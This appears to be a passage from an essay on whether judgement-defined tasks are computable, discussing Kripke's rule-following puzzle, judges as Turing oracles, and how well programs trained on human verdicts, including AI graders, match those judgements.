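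Kripke made the puzzle more exact in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. In his example, a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that this person has always meant "quus" by "plus", where x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. The correct answer would then be 5. All the person's past answers fit both functions. Saying "I meant the number I get by counting two heaps together" doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

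Gold's theorem assumes there is a function to learn. Kripke's sceptic goes further and says there may be no fact about which function the person meant, in which case even a learner who knew everything about the person could not find out.

The doubt about whether past answers settle a new case is hard to take seriously for addition, but it comes up in ordinary life when human judgement defines the task. Suppose an editor who has rejected every story with a talking animal receives one with a talking robot. The past rejections fit both a rule against talking animals and a rule against all non-human talkers. The editor may never have thought about robots. Like the cases that open texture leaves unsettled, this one may have no answer until the editor decides.

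The most natural reply is that what people mean depends on how they are disposed to answer, including answers they never give. On this view, someone who would have said 125 when asked for 68 + 57 meant addition by "plus". Kripke objected that people are disposed to answer only finitely many questions, since some numbers are too long to read, and that they are disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions determined meaning, someone who regularly forgot to carry would be correctly calculating some other function.

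The objection about mistakes is weaker when a judge's verdict is what makes an output correct. But if every verdict counts as correct, the judge can never be wrong. Wittgenstein wrote of a similar case, a person labelling private sensations, that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and concluded that we can't talk about "right" there. A compromise is to count only what the judge would say in good conditions, for example when rested and after reading the story twice. The judge can then make mistakes, but somebody has to choose the conditions.

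In Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, a person counts as meaning plus if their answers agree with the community's in enough cases. That works for addition because people's sums nearly always agree. In *TASTE*, researchers agreed on 53% of pairs before anyone selected the clear cases, so a community like theirs could correct very few individual verdicts.

### The judge as an oracle

A machine can also do a judgement-defined task by asking the judge, who then acts as one of Turing's oracles. An oracle answers in a single step when a machine writes a question on its tape. Turing did not explain how an oracle gets its answers, and said only that it cannot be a machine. To use a person as an oracle, we have to assume that they would always give the same answer to the same question. Real judges don't always do so, but the machine can record the first answer to each question and reuse it. The resulting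 function may then depend on when the machine asked.

A function is computable relative to an oracle if one Turing machine, with the oracle's help, gives the right output for every input after finitely many steps. For example, suppose an editor has to approve a caption for each photograph, and every photograph has at least one caption the editor would approve. The machine shows the editor each possible caption in turn and prints the first one approved. This is McCarthy's search with a person doing the testing, so choosing captions is computable relative to the editor.

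Being computable with an oracle is a much weaker property than being computable. Every function is computable relative to itself, because a machine can pass the input to the oracle and output the answer. With an oracle for the halting function, a machine could also compute the busy beaver function S(n). It would use the oracle to find which n-state machines halt, run each of those until it halts, and output the largest number of steps any of them took. No machine can compute either function without an oracle. So if a program does a task well when a person checks its proposals, that is no reason to think that it, or any other program, could do the task alone.

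An oracle doesn't make every task possible either. There are still only as many programs as whole numbers, too few to compute every function. Turing's argument also still applies, so no machine with a given oracle can decide, for every machine with the same oracle, whether it stops. An oracle that judged stories perfectly would presumably not help compute the halting function.

To rank 1,000 stories by comparing every pair, a judge would answer 499,500 questions. A program that sorts small groups and then merges them needs fewer than 9,000 answers, because once the judge has preferred X to Y and Y to Z, the program assumes that X beats Z. This assumption can fail when several judges decide each comparison by majority vote. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, the final ranking depends on which comparisons the program requests.

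### Programs that learn from verdicts

Engineers can train a program on past verdicts to avoid asking the judge every time. If the program always stops, it computes some function, but it is hard to show that this is the intended function, at least for the inputs people care about.

The most direct evidence is agreement with verdicts not used in training. Suppose we pick 300 new stories at random and the program agrees with the judge on all of them. If it disagreed on 1% of such stories, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. We can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate of disagreement is below 1%, but only for stories drawn from the same source. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model, prompt and institution* (2026) illustrates this limit with work from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham.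 A program that matches the examiners at one university may not match those at another. If the examiners have different standards, there is no single function for it to match.

A program's agreement with itself is much weaker evidence. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent graded the handwritten exams of 15 students twice, a week apart, and its two sets of marks were closer to each other than to the human grader's. In *Feasibility of a Specialized Large Language Model for Postgraduate Medical Examination Preparation*, three human examiners and three AI examiners marked a total of 504 scripts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.522 among the AI examiners, 0.275 among the humans, and 0.357 between the two groups. The AI examiners were more consistent than the humans, but a program that gave every script the same mark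 would be more consistent still. Human agreement was also so low that the examiners may not have shared a standard for the program to learn.

Another useful test is to change something that should not affect the judgement. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, some models' preferences shifted by up to 25 percentage points. Both researchers and models were instructed not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did. When the experimenters removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one. Models that received examples of past preferences often learned shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. These models computed functions that only partly match the researchers' judgements, and an agreement rate alone would not have shown how they differ.

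### Simulating the judge

One could object that the differences between judges and occasions matter less than this suggests, because we can fix both. Suppose one judge, in one exact physical condition, is put in a quiet room at nine in the morning with a story, an hour to read it and two buttons marked "interesting" and "dull". For every story, there is something the judge would do. If a Turing machine can simulate the judge, it can compute which button they would press, so the function from stories to button presses is computable.

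This is a strong argument, and fixing the conditions deals with the problem of judges who change their minds. Its premise is the simulation thesis applied to one person, not Church's thesis. For stories short enough to read in an hour, the table argument is enough without that premise. If chance events in the brain can affect the verdict, the output would have to be a probability, which a simulation might calculate to any desired accuracy.

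However, the judge can be in that exact condition only once, because after one story they have read it and an hour has passed. So people could observe only one of the function's values, and all the others concern what the judge would have done. We could not compare a simulation's outputs with those values, so we would have to trust its model of the judge's brain. The function may also not be the one we wanted, since most people who ask whether a story is interesting don't mean to ask what one reader would press at nine o'clock after a bad night.

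In a 1948 lecture, von Neumann said that some network of nerve cells can realise anything that people can put completely into words. He thought that people can fully describe any particular piece of behaviour, and that denying this would be "a form of logical mysticism". He was less sure that they can fully describe a whole ability, such as seeing that two shapes are alike. A definition of "triangle" that matches what people see has to cover figures with straight sides, curved sides, gaps in the sides, and no sides at all, only shading. As the list grows, its boundaries get vaguer, and triangles are a tiny part of what people can recognise. He suggested that the simplest way to say what counts as a visual likeness might be to describe the connections in the visual part of the brain.

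If he was right, the judge might still be computable. A description of the connections would be finite, and a Turing machine can simulate a network of his simplified nerve cells step by step. Normally people say what a program should do, write the program, and compare the two. But if the simplest specification of the task is the judge's own brain, then specifying the task already amounts to copying the judge, and there is nothing simpler than the judge to check the copy against.

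Von Neumann raised only the possibility that a brain is the simplest description of its own judgements. He said there was no basis for guessing whether a definition in words would take thousands of volumes or millions. Much of a brain's detail may not affect its judgements, in which case a shorter description would do. Programs that recognise objects in photographs partly support his suggestion. Nobody has replaced them with a definition in words, and what they have learned consists of long lists of numbers, as he might have expected. But those numbers don't describe the connections in anyone's brain, so copying the brain is not the only alternative to a definition in words. Engineers can test such a program because people agree well enough about which photographs show cats. To test a program that picks out interesting stories, they would first have to decide whose judgements it should match.
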